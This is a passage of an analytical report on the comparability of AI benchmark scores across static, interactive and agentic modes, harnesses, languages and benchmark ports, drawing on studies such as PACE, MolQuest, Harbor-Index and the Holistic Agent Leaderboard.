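The gap of 33 points probably overstates GPT-5's difficulty with searching. The designers kept only problems that Claude 3.5 Sonnet could solve with the documents supplied, which pushes scores in that mode towards 100%. They did not run the same check on the search version. For 12% of the sampled problems, no model found the solution, perhaps because some documents were almost impossible to find. The designers had removed the main character's name from 30% of the documents. On the problems that at least one model solved, GPT-5 scored about 76%.

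The two modes also differ in how well they rank models. When nearly all models solve the written problems, the scores do little to show which is best. On the search version, the 12 models scored from 13% to 68%, but their ranking largely reflected how they search.

In other tests, tools give the model information it would otherwise lack. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) asked questions with and without document retrieval, and, following Laban's comparison, in one message or several. It tested every combination of these conditions, whereas PIRLS did not test every combination of text and mode. Retrieval improved the answers overall, but every retrieval method did worse when the question was split across messages, and the best method declined the most. The benefit of retrieval therefore depended on the form of the conversation, so measuring the two effects separately and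 adding them would not give their combined effect.

Letting a model control its own searches doesn't always help, either. *Bridging Static and Agentic RAG for Taiwanese Historical Question Answering* (2026) compared a fixed retrieval procedure with one the model directed and found no reliable overall difference. Relevance improved significantly (p = 0.03), but it was one of four ratings, so this is weak evidence.

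### When interaction raises the score

Interaction can help a model by letting it check its work and try again. Suppose each attempt succeeds half the time and the model can detect failures. With up to three independent attempts, its chance of success would be $1-0.5^3$, or 87.5%, although it is no better at any single attempt. Interaction can also help by breaking a long problem into steps.

A chemistry experiment shows both gains and losses on the same tasks. In *MolQuest*, Han, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to work out the structures of 530 molecules from laboratory measurements. In one version, the model received all the data and wrote down the structure. In the other, it requested measurements one at a time from 14 simulated tools and decided when to stop. The table shows eight of the models.

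| Model | All data at once | Data on request | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 52.1% | 48.3% | −3.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.1% | 51.5% | +0.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.2% | 22.1% | −8.1 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 20.6% | 11.3% | −9.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 20.4% | 16.6% | −3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.4% | 11.7% | +4.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.7% | 11.3% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3 Max | 4.7% | 15.3% | +10.6 |
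| Average of all 12 | 21.2% | 20.9% | −0.3 |

The average hardly changed because gains by seven models offset losses by five. Qwen3 Max rose from last place to seventh, and Kimi K2 Thinking fell from fifth to a tie for tenth. The two Gemini 3 models swapped places at the top, but the margins were too small to mean much.

Han and colleagues attribute the gains to the step-by-step procedure, which means a model doesn't have to handle everything at once, and the losses to poor planning of the measurements. The results for the two versions of DeepSeek V3.2 suggest a more specific explanation. The ordinary version did better with interaction, while the version that reasons at length before answering did worse. A prompt that asks for the structure directly may leave the ordinary version little room to work through the problem, and interaction may provide more. Qwen3 Max's results fit this explanation,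 since only 14% of its structures had the right molecular formula when it received all the data at once, compared with 48% when it requested the data.

If so, the static test underestimated what these models knew about chemistry. The interactive version removed part of this mode effect but also required the models to choose measurements. A version that supplied all the data but required the same step-by-step work would separate the two effects.

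Interaction improves scores more consistently when the task is to write a research report. In *IDRBench* (2026), seven models carried out the same 100 research tasks both on their own and interactively. Interaction raised the score in 74.4% of the 700 cases and lowered it in 19.9%. Models that scored lower on their own generally gained more, and the ranking changed. But a model that can ask what the report should cover may get information it doesn't have when working alone, so the gain doesn't show that the model became better at research.

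### Agent tasks turned back into questions

Researchers can also turn agent tasks into questions. *APTBench* (2025) does this for base models, which have not yet had the training they need to act as agents. It takes a plan or an action from a successful attempt by a person or an agent and adds wrong alternatives to make a multiple-choice question. *System1-Arena* (2026) covers 3,481 recorded agent steps with 6,943 questions, such as which action to take next or whether the task is complete. It also includes full tasks, in which a fixed harness presents the available actions as typed questions at every step.

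A recorded step spares the model from the consequences of its own mistakes. If a task has *n* steps, the model gets each one right with probability *p*, and any mistake is fatal, then

$$P(\text{success}) = p^n$$

A model that answers 95% of the single-step questions correctly would complete only 36% of 20-step tasks. Compounding errors alone would produce this 59-point gap, even without a mode effect. Real agents can sometimes recover from a mistake, which narrows the gap, but they can also get into situations that never occur in a record of successful attempts.

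*From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) provides the most closely matched comparison of whole tasks. Its tasks involve actions with consequences, such as refunding a customer who was charged twice. The same 100 cases appeared in a question version and an agent version. In the question version, the model saw all the relevant records and a proposed action, and judged whether the action was permitted. In the agent version, it had to look up the records, work out the action and carry it out.

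DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.2 judged 95 to 99% of the cases correctly but, as agents, completed only 28 to 52% of them. This gap can't be attributed to the mode alone, because much else differed between the two tests. The proposed action was correct in all 100 cases, so a model that approved everything would have scored 100%, although the models did reject all 24 incorrect actions in a separate check. The scoring was also stricter for agents, because a correct refund counted as a failure if the agent had not first established every required fact.

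Lin and colleagues therefore ran a second comparison, with 33 tasks in three versions each. In one version the proposed action was valid, in another it had a wrong detail, and in the third a decisive record was missing. In both modes, the model now had to choose whether to allow, block or defer the action. The modes differed only in whether the model received the evidence or had to retrieve it. The table shows how many percentage points higher the question score was than the agent score for the three combinations of model and harness included in both comparisons.

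| Model and harness | First comparison | Second comparison |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Inspect | +43.0 | +11.1 |
| GLM-5.2, ZCode | +66.0 | +13.1 |
| GLM-5.2, Inspect | +69.0 | −10.1 |

The comparisons used different sets of cases, and DeepSeek's second figure covers only 81 of the 99 scenarios because of technical failures. Even so, most of the original gap seems to have come from the need to construct and carry out the action and from the stricter scoring. The gap in the second comparison was 5.1 points, or about five scenarios, for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, two stronger models run in their makers' own harnesses.

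Some of the remaining differences have more to do with the format of the answers than with the evidence, because an invalid answer counts as wrong. GLM-5.2 with Inspect gave 23 invalid answers in the question version and one in the agent version, which is more than enough to explain why it did better as an agent. Claude Opus 5 with Inspect gave 5 invalid answers in the question version and 24 in the agent version, and most of the 22.2-point gap between its scores could disappear if its answers were in a valid format.

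## Predicting agent scores from question scores across many models

In the matched tasks above, many models did much worse when they had to act than when they had to answer. But models that do well on questions also tend to do well as agents, so a cheap set of questions might predict agent scores. The best evidence for this comes from *PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026), which used 100 ordinary test questions to predict a model's score on an agentic benchmark and missed by 3.8 percentage points on average.

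At their prices for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a full run of SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent tries to fix 500 real software bugs, costs about $600. Running the 100 questions used to predict that score costs about a dollar.

### How PACE works

PACE draws on 19 non-agentic benchmarks, with about 44,000 questions on subjects such as maths, science, planning, short programs and images. Song and colleagues had the scores of 14 models on these questions and on four agentic benchmarks. For each agentic benchmark, they took these steps:

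1. They set one model aside.
2. For each question *i*, they calculated the rank correlation $\rho_i$ between the other 13 models' scores on the question and their scores on the agentic benchmark. A rank correlation is 1 if two lists put the models in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.
3. They chose some questions with the largest $|\rho_i|$ and others with the largest $h_i|\rho_i|$, where $h_i$ is how much the question contributes to the main patterns in the whole table of question scores. This gave 100 questions in total.
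4. For each of the two sets, they fitted a regression that converts the 13 models' answers into agentic scores. The final prediction is a weighted average of the two.
5. They predicted the score of the model they had set aside, then repeated everything for each of the other models.

The sign of $\rho_i$ doesn't matter, so PACE can use a question that the better agents tend to get wrong. A separate regression predicts which of two models will do better.

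| Agentic benchmark | Task | Mean error (points) | Rank correlation | Pairs ordered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | Answer questions by searching the web and using tools | 5.8 | 0.79 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix software bugs | 2.1 | 0.67 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | Fix bugs reported with images | 2.2 | 0.89 | 85% |
| SWT-Bench | Write tests that expose a bug | 5.1 | 0.89 | 90% |
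| Average | | 3.8 | 0.81 | 84% |

The paper's main figures are a mean error under 4%, a rank correlation above 0.80, about 85% of pairs in the right order, and a cost far below 1% of a full run. These are averages, and results on some benchmarks are worse. On GAIA, whose tasks are cheap, the questions cost slightly more than 1% of a full run.

The mean error is hard to interpret without the spread of the models' scores. SWE-bench Verified has the smallest error but the least accurate predicted ranking, probably because the 14 models have similar scores on it. Song and colleagues also tried the Lasso, a standard regression that selects its own questions. Its predictions barely tracked the order of the models on SWE-bench Verified (a correlation of 0.15), yet its mean error was only 2.8 points, so an error of 2.1 on that benchmark is not impressive.

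### What 14 models can show

With 44,000 questions to choose from, some will match the ranking of 13 models by luck. The Lasso overfitted badly as a result. Its average error over the four benchmarks was 0.5 points when it was fitted to all 14 models and 5.7 points on models left out of the fitting. PACE's error rose much less, from 2.9 to 3.8 points, so its more cautious selection seems to work.

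The results are still fragile. Song and colleagues give no error bars, but with 14 models, an observed correlation of 0.67 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9. PACE fits its regressions to many resampled versions of each agentic benchmark so that a few unusual tasks don't dominate the fit. Without this step, the correlation for SWE-bench Verified falls from 0.67 to 0.39. The number of questions matters less, since 25 did about as well as 100.

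The choice of questions is also odd. Fixing the bugs in SWE-bench Verified requires only text, but 63 of the 100 questions come from two visual benchmarks, and only 7 involve writing code. Song and colleagues explain that most of the models can already answer the coding questions, so the visual questions distinguish between models better. That may be partly because some of the 14 models, such as DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Coder, can't accept images.

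In either case, the questions predict bug fixing without being part of it. A developer who made a model better at visual puzzles could raise its predicted score without making it any better at fixing bugs. Song and colleagues warn that developers might deliberately train on the chosen questions, but the prediction could also go wrong by accident.

They also tested every agent in one harness, OpenHands, and say they don't know whether the results would hold in others. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) treats the model and the harness as separate inputs when predicting success on coding tasks, which seems more realistic.

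#### Predicting a new kind of model

Leaving out one model tests whether PACE works for a model like the other 13. A new model may be much stronger or trained differently. Song and colleagues expect larger errors for such models and advise refreshing the set of models from time to time.

In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) used 19 benchmarks to compare 11 methods for predicting a model's full score from its answers to some of the same benchmark's questions. When they fitted a regression only to models with less than 80% accuracy, its predictions became substantially worse for stronger models. Few methods did better in that setting than averaging the answers in the sample. PACE's predictions are harder to make because they concern performance on other tasks in another mode.

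Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) report more encouraging results in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*. Their method, BenchPress, predicts missing scores in a table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks, both static and agentic. They tested it on 27 models, predicting each model's scores using only five of its known scores and the scores of models released earlier. The typical error was 4.8 points. This somewhat understates the error because it counts the five known scores as errors of zero. Still, the result suggests that rough predictions often work for the next model in a familiar line.

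### Prediction and comparability

As with the Swedish pupils' later school results, good prediction doesn't rule out a large mode effect. Suppose six models take the same tasks as questions and as agents, and score as follows:

| Model | Question score | Agent score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| B | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| C | 70 | 40 | 30 |
| D | 80 | 50 | 30 |
| E | 90 | 60 | 30 |
| F | 85 | 35 | 50 |

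The rank correlation is 0.83, and 13 of the 15 pairs of models are in the same order in both columns, a result similar to PACE's. But every model loses at least 30 points. A regression's constant term would absorb this shared loss, much as the ePIRLS scaling absorbed any average loss from the websites.

Model F shows the other problem. A regression fitted to the first five models subtracts 30 from the question score, so it predicts that F will score 55 as an agent, but F scores 35. Anyone choosing between C and F by their question scores would pick F, although C is the better agent.

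The PIRLS link is meant to make a score of 520 represent the same level of reading on paper and on screen. A PACE prediction of 55 is weaker, because it means only that models with similar answers have tended to score about 55. That is good enough for deciding which models deserve a full agentic test, but it is a poor basis for claiming that a particular model can or can't do something as an agent, since the prediction is likely to fail for an unusual model. PACE also can't measure a mode effect, because its questions and agentic tasks differ in content as well as mode.

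### Is agentic skill a separate ability?

If one general ability accounted for nearly all benchmark scores, that would explain why question scores predict agent scores. Researchers have looked for such an ability with factor analysis and related methods, like those Baghaei and colleagues applied to ordinary and online reading. In the AI studies, models replace the pupils, and whole benchmarks usually replace the questions.

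Several analyses find one dominant factor in benchmark scores. It accounts for about half of the variation in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, 75% in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), which covers 156 models and 10 benchmarks, and 79% in Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026), which covers 96 model configurations and 12 benchmarks. Some of Zhu's configurations are the same model at different effort settings.

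There is less agreement about a second factor. Epoch AI found one of borderline significance, with computer-use and other agentic benchmarks on one side and vision and the hardest maths on the other. The five models that scored highest on it were all Claude and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, hence the name "Claudiness". It may reflect Anthropic's focus on agentic coding more than a natural division between abilities. In BenchPress, the second factor has coding and long documents on one side, and web-searching agents and competition maths on the other. Agentic work and maths are opposed in one analysis and partly grouped in the other, so neither result is good evidence for a single agentic ability.

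#### A small sample can hide a second factor

Zhu's test is the most direct. Four of its 12 benchmarks involve professional work or several steps of tool use, and Zhu calls these economic. Zhu decided in advance to count a factor only if it was larger than those that random data of the same size would usually produce. Only one factor met this rule, so the economic benchmarks did not form a separate factor.

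But this test could easily miss a separate agentic ability. The size of a factor is its *eigenvalue*, roughly the number of benchmarks' worth of variation it explains. To pass, the second factor needed an eigenvalue of about 1.57, and the observed value was 0.91. Suppose that the four economic benchmarks measure one ability and the other eight another, that the two abilities correlate at ρ, and that benchmarks of the same kind correlate at 0.8. The second eigenvalue would then be

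$$\lambda_2 = 5-\sqrt{1.6^2+32\,(0.8\rho)^2}$$

If the two abilities correlated at ρ = 0.87, as online and ordinary reading do, this value would be only 0.75, and the rule would yield a single factor. It would yield a second only if the correlation were below about 0.67.

Zhu also tried to predict each economic benchmark from the other 11. Three factors explained 81% of the variation in the economic scores, compared with 77% for a simple average of the other benchmarks. This suggests that a single number leaves out some predictive information, but the advantage disappeared with another family of prediction methods. The predictors also included the other economic benchmarks, so the result doesn't show how well static tests alone predict agentic ones.

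#### The range of models matters

Correlations between benchmarks also depend on which models the researchers include. Suppose two tests measure exactly the same ability, and each has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the models' true scores have a standard deviation of σ, the two tests will correlate at

$$r=\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+5^2}$$

For models ranging from very weak to very strong (σ = 20), this is 0.94. For a group of similar models (σ = 5), it is 0.50, although the tests haven't changed. Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* gives a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, but warns that models released years apart will rank similarly on almost any test. In Zhu's data, release date accounts for about half of the variation in the general factor. Question scores are therefore likely to be less informative for choosing between this month's leading models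 than the published correlations suggest.

The same problem weakens some of the evidence on the other side. *APTBench* reports that base models' scores on common question benchmarks poorly predict how their later, fully trained versions do as agents. But most of the scores on two of those benchmarks lie between 80 and 90, which leaves little variation to predict from. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found only weak correlations between static tests of long-document reading and agentic tasks, especially coding and tool use. However, it tested just ten models and correlated the absolute score gaps between pairs of models, ignoring which model in each pair was better.

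A strong general factor may also weaken over time. According to *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025), Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found that the share of variation explained by one component fell from as much as 92% to about 64% as models specialised in reasoning appeared. Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general factor. Models may have one underlying ability that helps with everything, or developers may be working on everything at once. In the second case, question scores would predict agent scores only while developers kept training for both. A company that trained mainly for question tests could produce a model like F.

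### The same questions in different languages

Analyses of benchmark totals can't show whether individual items behave the same way in two versions of a test. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) examined this for translations in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* About 100 models answered 250 maths problems in 11 languages and 400 general-knowledge questions in seven. The design is close to a study of measurement invariance, with language in place of mode.

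Dhar and colleagues fitted item response models separately in each language, then checked whether the items ranked in the same order across languages. The table shows the average rank correlations between languages, next to the PIRLS correlations between paper and screen.

| Item property | Maths, between languages | General knowledge, between languages | PIRLS, paper and screen |
|---|---|---|---|
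| Difficulty | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.88 |
| Discrimination | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.82 |
| Guessing | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.59 |

The PIRLS team thought a correlation of 0.88 was too low to link the two modes through items, and the correlations between languages are far lower. Part of the difference is probably noise, because about 100 models give much less information about an item than thousands of pupils. Noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since two halves of the models agreed well within each language. Closely related languages also had higher correlations than average. In the simplest statistical model, which estimates only difficulty, the correlation on the maths problems was 0.67 between English and Spanish but 0.19 between French and Telugu.

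The classical test for a shifted item compares test takers of equal ability in two groups. Dhar and colleagues argue that the test doesn't fit their case because language affects how well a model performs, so "equal ability" in English and Swahili has no clear meaning. As with paper and screen, one can't tell from the answers alone whether the models are worse at maths in Swahili or the problems are harder.

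They got around the problem with *anchor items*, the quarter of items whose difficulty rank changed least between languages. They used these to align the difficulty scales, then tested whether the remaining items had shifted relative to English. On average, 48% of the maths items and 32% of the general-knowledge items had shifted. The test would miss a translation effect that made every item harder by the same amount, because the anchors would shift too.

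If the construct is mathematical ability regardless of language, an analyst could also align the scales by holding the models' ability constant across versions, since the same models took every version, and attributing the whole average difference to language. PIRLS linked its two modes in much the same way, through equivalent pupils. This method would make no sense if the construct were the ability to do maths in Swahili.

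The percentages of shifted items may also be too high. The significance test treats the models as independent, but many public models are modified copies of a few originals. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) warn about this in *AI Cartography*, their analysis of more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard. A hundred related models provide less information than a hundred unrelated ones, so some apparent shifts could be quirks of one model family.

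Model rankings were much more stable across languages than item properties. Dhar and colleagues chose half of the maths problems using item properties from one language, then ranked models on those problems in another. These rankings correlated at about 0.95 with those from the full test in the second language. Careful selection probably contributed little, because random halves of the maths test within a single language did about as well, at 0.96. The general-knowledge rankings were less stable, with correlations from 0.73 to 0.88 depending on the item response model. The maths results show that rankings can correlate at about 0.95 even when nearly half of the items shift.

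## Changing the software and the environment around the same model

Agentic testing includes many modes, although this report has so far treated it as one. On GAIA, one of the benchmarks in the PACE study, GPT-5-mini solved 25% of the tasks with one harness and 70% with another. The tasks and grading were the same.

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, ran eight models on 54 benchmarks, with two harnesses for each model and three runs per combination. Every model used Terminus-2, which lets a model type commands into a terminal but has no built-in tools for searching the web or viewing images. Each model also used a harness from its own maker, which was Codex for OpenAI's models, Claude Code for Anthropic's and Gemini CLI for Google's. The table shows the results on GAIA's 165 tasks.

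| Model | Terminus-2 | Maker's harness | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.7% | 67.1% | −0.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.2% | 67.1% | +5.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8% | 36.4% | −20.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.9% | 67.9% | +15.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.4% | 76.0% | +34.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.3% | 57.0% | +25.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 25.3% | 70.1% | +44.8 |
| GPT-5-nano | 16.4% | 42.8% | +26.4 |

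The models score an average of 16 points higher with their makers' harnesses, but adding 16 points to every Terminus-2 score would be badly wrong for most of them. The rank correlation between the two columns is about zero. Some of the reordering is probably noise, since the top five models in the right-hand column are within nine points of each other. But noise can't explain how GPT-5-mini rose from seventh to second, or how Gemini 3 Flash fell from third to last.

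### Comparing models and comparing systems

Both rankings can be correct because they compare different things. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, give the example of two models that score 62 and 58 on the same benchmark. The four-point gap is evidence about the models if both ran in the same harness, but about two complete systems if each ran in a harness built for it.

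Zhu and colleagues therefore ask testers to declare two things. The *candidate boundary* is the line between what they are comparing and what merely surrounds it. The *condition policy* says whether everything outside that line stays fixed or varies according to a plan made in advance. Different claims need different things to stay the same:

| Claim | What stays the same | What may differ |
|---|---|---|
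| One model is better than another | Harness, environment, grader, time and cost limits | The model |
| One complete system is better than another | Tasks, environment, grader, time and cost limits | The model and its harness |
| A model or system holds up when conditions change | The model or system | Conditions chosen in advance |

A study of mode effects gives the same test taker the same test in different ways. Whether the harness counts as part of the mode depends on the claim. If the claim is about GPT-5-mini, the 45-point difference between its GAIA scores in Codex and Terminus-2 is a mode effect. If the claim is about complete systems, GPT-5-mini in Codex and GPT-5-mini in Terminus-2 are two different test takers, and one is better at GAIA than the other.

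In the GAIA table, Gemini 3.1 Pro beats GPT-5.4 when both run in Terminus-2, but GPT-5.4 in Codex beats Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI. The table doesn't show which model is better at web research in general.

Using one harness for all models makes the comparison equal but not necessarily representative. GAIA requires web searches, which a model in Terminus-2 has to do from a command line, so the scores partly measure how well each model copes without a search tool. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a reference harness is not neutral and may suit some model families better than others. Using two or three reference harnesses would at least show when a ranking depends on the choice of harness.

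Many smaller differences can also affect a score. Zhu and colleagues point out that the same model weights can give different outputs in different inference engines, the programs that run the model. A provider's content filter may block a request before it reaches the model. One harness may repair a badly formatted tool call while another rejects it. Such a difference affects one answer in a chat test, but in an agentic test it can change the model's next action, its later inputs, and the rest of the attempt.

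#### Objections

Zhu and colleagues reject the view that static benchmarks already measure agentic ability, because in a static test the model's actions never change what it sees next. They accept that questions can test skills an agent needs, such as planning or knowing which tool to use, and that a recorded history can test a single decision. Their argument is a good reason not to treat question scores as measurements of agentic performance, but it doesn't rule out using those scores to predict it, which PACE does with some success.

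Others hope that a shared protocol will make results comparable. The best known is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to tools and data. MCP standardizes how a harness gets its list of available tools. It doesn't specify how the harness constructs prompts, stores memories and handles errors, or which grader and budget the testers use, so two laboratories could both follow MCP and still run very different tests.

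Another suggestion is to test every model in a popular commercial agent. But the agent's developers may have tuned it to their own model, so the test would partly measure how well other models fit the agent.

Shi and colleagues have some evidence on this from running nine models on Harbor-Index, a set of 82 difficult tasks. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 51 tasks between them in their makers' harnesses and 38 in Terminus-2. Six models from other companies solved 25 in Claude Code and 29 in Terminus-2. So the commercial harnesses helped only the models made by the same companies. But those three models were also the strongest, and stronger models may make better use of any good harness. Each result comes from a single run.

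Zhu and colleagues also consider whether a common harness would discourage people from inventing better ones. They recommend separate leaderboards for models and for complete systems, so that a better memory or planning method counts as an improvement to the system. This seems sensible, though it means that no single ranking would identify the best agent.

### How much the harness matters on average

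Shi and colleagues conclude that the model affects scores more than the harness does. They fitted a statistical model in which each score is the sum of a baseline, a model effect, a harness effect, a benchmark effect and random error. The best and worst models differed by 45.1 percentage points, while the best and worst harnesses differed by 8.7.

The ratio is correct for this set of models, but it understates how much the harness matters for most practical choices. The 45-point gap is between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5-nano, a small and cheap model. The leading models from the three companies differed by at most 10.6 points, not much more than the difference between harnesses.

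The calculation also assumes that a harness adds or subtracts the same amount for every model and benchmark. A harness that adds 30 points on one benchmark and subtracts 30 on another would have an estimated effect of zero. The GAIA results show that this assumption can be badly wrong.

ResearchCodeBench, in which models write code from research papers, is a more extreme case. No model reached 1% on it with Terminus-2, but GPT-5.4 scored 87% with Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 83% with Gemini CLI. Terminus-2 almost certainly didn't work properly with this benchmark.

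Shi and colleagues also tried to predict each benchmark's scores from scores on the others, treating every combination of model and harness as a separate test taker. ResearchCodeBench was the hardest to predict, which they take as a sign that it measures an ability the other benchmarks cover poorly. The near-zero scores with Terminus-2 are a simpler explanation.

Harness effects can be mistaken for an ability in other analyses too. When Shi and colleagues included only the Terminus-2 results, one component explained 73.7% of the variation in benchmark scores. When they added the other harnesses, its share fell to 67.1%, and a second component, which explained 10.1%, completely separated the Terminus-2 results from the rest. If a study looks for a separate agentic ability in published scores from different harnesses, a second factor may therefore reflect the software.

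#### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

An earlier study, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), found the same kind of interaction. It tested nine models, all now outdated, on nine benchmarks, in 21,730 task attempts that cost about $40,000 in total.

One of the benchmarks, Online Mind2Web, tests agents on real websites. Kapoor and colleagues ran it with Browser-Use, which controls a browser through automation software, and SeeAct, which works from screenshots. Claude models did better with Browser-Use, while OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct. A leaderboard that used only one of these harnesses would have given one company's models an advantage.

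Costs differed much more than accuracy. GPT-5 with SeeAct cost $171 and Claude Sonnet 4 with Browser-Use cost $1,577, but their scores were only two points apart. A $500 cost limit would have allowed the first run to finish but not the second.

Kapoor and colleagues also compared harnesses designed for a single benchmark with a general-purpose harness. The specialised harness was more accurate in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of research papers, and in 11 of 12 on a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified. The general-purpose harness was cheaper in 20 of the 24 comparisons. A company that publishes results from a specialised harness may therefore report better performance than users will get from the same model in ordinary software.

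The study's results show that more reasoning effort didn't reliably help these models, but not that it harmed them. Its most surprising claim is that more effort lowered accuracy in most runs, but the count behind that claim, 21 of 36 comparisons, includes ties. If effort made no difference and there were no ties, chance alone would give about 18 drops in accuracy, with a standard deviation of 3. Most of the comparisons also rest on single runs, because repeating them was too expensive.

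### Does a benchmark survive a move to new software?

Harbor is a system for running many different benchmarks in one format. Shi and colleagues have moved more than 80 benchmarks to it and sort them into three classes:

- *agentic* benchmarks, designed for agents from the start, such as SWE-bench Verified;
- *non-agentic* benchmarks, which ask for an answer from the prompt alone and which, they say, tools would not meaningfully change;
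- *modified-agentic* benchmarks, mostly coding tests that began as questions but give measurably different results when the model can use a computer.

Labeling a benchmark non-agentic implies invariance, and some of Harbor's results contradict this. SimpleQA tests whether a model can recall short facts, but Harbor lets agents use the internet. GPT-5-nano got 16% right with Terminus-2 and 76% with Codex, probably because it looked up the answers in the Codex run, so the higher score is a poor measure of recall. Shi and colleagues also list the puzzles in Reasoning Gym as non-agentic, although they report substantially higher scores when agents write code to solve them than when models answer directly.

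#### Checks against the original

Before accepting a benchmark into Harbor, Shi and colleagues usually run a *parity experiment*. They test the same model and agent on the same tasks in the original software and in Harbor, normally three times in each. The table shows six of these small comparability studies, with standard errors calculated from the repeated runs.

| Benchmark | Tasks checked | Runs on each side | Original | Harbor |
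|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 198 of 198 | 3 | 87.9 ± 0.6 | 87.2 ± 0.3 |
| MMMLU (questions in many languages) | 150 of 210,630 | 5 | 63.5 ± 0.5 | 63.3 ± 0.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 499 of 500 | 3 | 56.3 ± 0.0 | 54.5 ± 0.7 |
| Frontier-CS (algorithms) | 10 of 172 | 3 | 68.9 ± 11.5 | 53.4 ± 9.9 |
| GAIA2 (simulated apps) | 100 of 800 | 2 | 6.0 ± 1.0 | 6.0 ± 0.0 |
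| MMAU (audio) | 1,000 of 1,000 | 3 | 56.6 ± 0.8 | 56.6 ± 0.8 |

In most of the published checks, the two average scores are within about two points of each other, which is good evidence that moving a benchmark need not change its scores much. But the checks have no fixed tolerance. A benchmark passes if the gap between the averages is consistent with their standard errors, so a noisier check is easier to pass. Frontier-CS passed with a gap of 15.5 points because the standard error of the gap is about 15.

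A stricter rule would set the largest acceptable difference, δ, in advance. If *D* is the measured difference, SE its standard error and *t* the multiplier for a 95% confidence interval, the benchmark would pass only if

$$|D| + t\cdot\mathrm{SE} < \delta$$

With δ set at 3 points, MMMLU would pass, with a left-hand side of about 1.8, but Frontier-CS would fail, at about 58. More noise now makes the test harder to pass, as it should.

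Even this rule would not help when the model fails nearly every task. In the check of SWE-smith, another collection of software bugs, Claude 3 Haiku scored 0% on both versions, which could easily happen even if one version were much harder than the other. Most checks also use a single model, so they would miss a change that affects other models differently. The standard errors reflect only variation between runs, not the choice of tasks, which matters when a check uses 150 questions to represent 210,630.

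The checks also don't test whether a model scores the same in a chat window as it does in an agent like Codex. If the original benchmark has no agent, Shi and colleagues add one to the original software as well, so the match on GPQA Diamond shows only that Codex scores about the same in two pieces of software.

Two benchmarks passed and still had serious problems. MMAU is meant to test how well models understand speech, music and other sounds, but reviewers later found that Harbor gave the agents only a text transcript, so they could not, for instance, judge a speaker's emotion from their voice. The scores may have matched because both sides used the transcript.

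GAIA2 simulates phone apps in which new events occur while the agent works. Human reviewers examined four of its tasks, and in all four an event that the grader required never happened. One agent ran for 36 hours without receiving any notifications. The parity experiment had used GAIA2's own agent, but the main evaluation connected other agents through a different interface, which the experiment hadn't tested.

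#### Bridge evaluations

Zhu and colleagues propose a more informative check for new versions of a benchmark. In a *bridge evaluation*, the same group of models takes both the old and new versions, on the same tasks where possible. If all the scores shift by about the same amount and the models' ranking stays the same, the benchmark's developers can publish the results as one linked series. Otherwise they should treat the versions as separate tests.

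This resembles the PIRLS bridge sample, except that the same models take both versions, so nobody needs to assume that two groups are equivalent. Using several models would also show whether the change affects some more than others, which Harbor's single-model checks usually can't.

The models have to stay the same, though, and testers can't always be sure that they do. Kapoor and colleagues found that the provider Together AI had replaced DeepSeek R1 with a newer version under the same name. OpenRouter, another service, could send successive requests to copies of a model with weights at different levels of numerical precision. A tester who runs the old version of a benchmark in March and the new one in June may be comparing two different models without knowing it.

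### Time limits, instructions and graders

Time limits can affect agents much as they affect pupils. For many Harbor-Index tasks, Shi and colleagues set the limit at about 1.2 times the time the fastest leading model had needed. On those tasks, a model that needs 1.5 times as long as the fastest one fails, even if its answer would have been good. The six lower-scoring models ran out of time in 36.7% of their attempts, compared with 18.7% for the top three, so some of the difference in their scores may reflect speed.

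The harness also affects speed. On the same tasks, 42% of attempts timed out in Terminus-2 and 26% in the other harnesses. The size of the harness effect therefore depends on the time limit, just as the drop in scores on screen in the Norwegian reading study depended on how the researchers treated questions students didn't reach.

Instructions can conflict when a benchmark and a harness come from different developers. AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, tells agents to return a blank answer if they can't find the information. Kapoor and colleagues ran it with a harness that told agents to write an answer and mark the attempt as unsuccessful. Some models explained why they had no answer, and the grader marked the explanation wrong. A model that followed the harness's instructions could easily score lower than one that ignored them.

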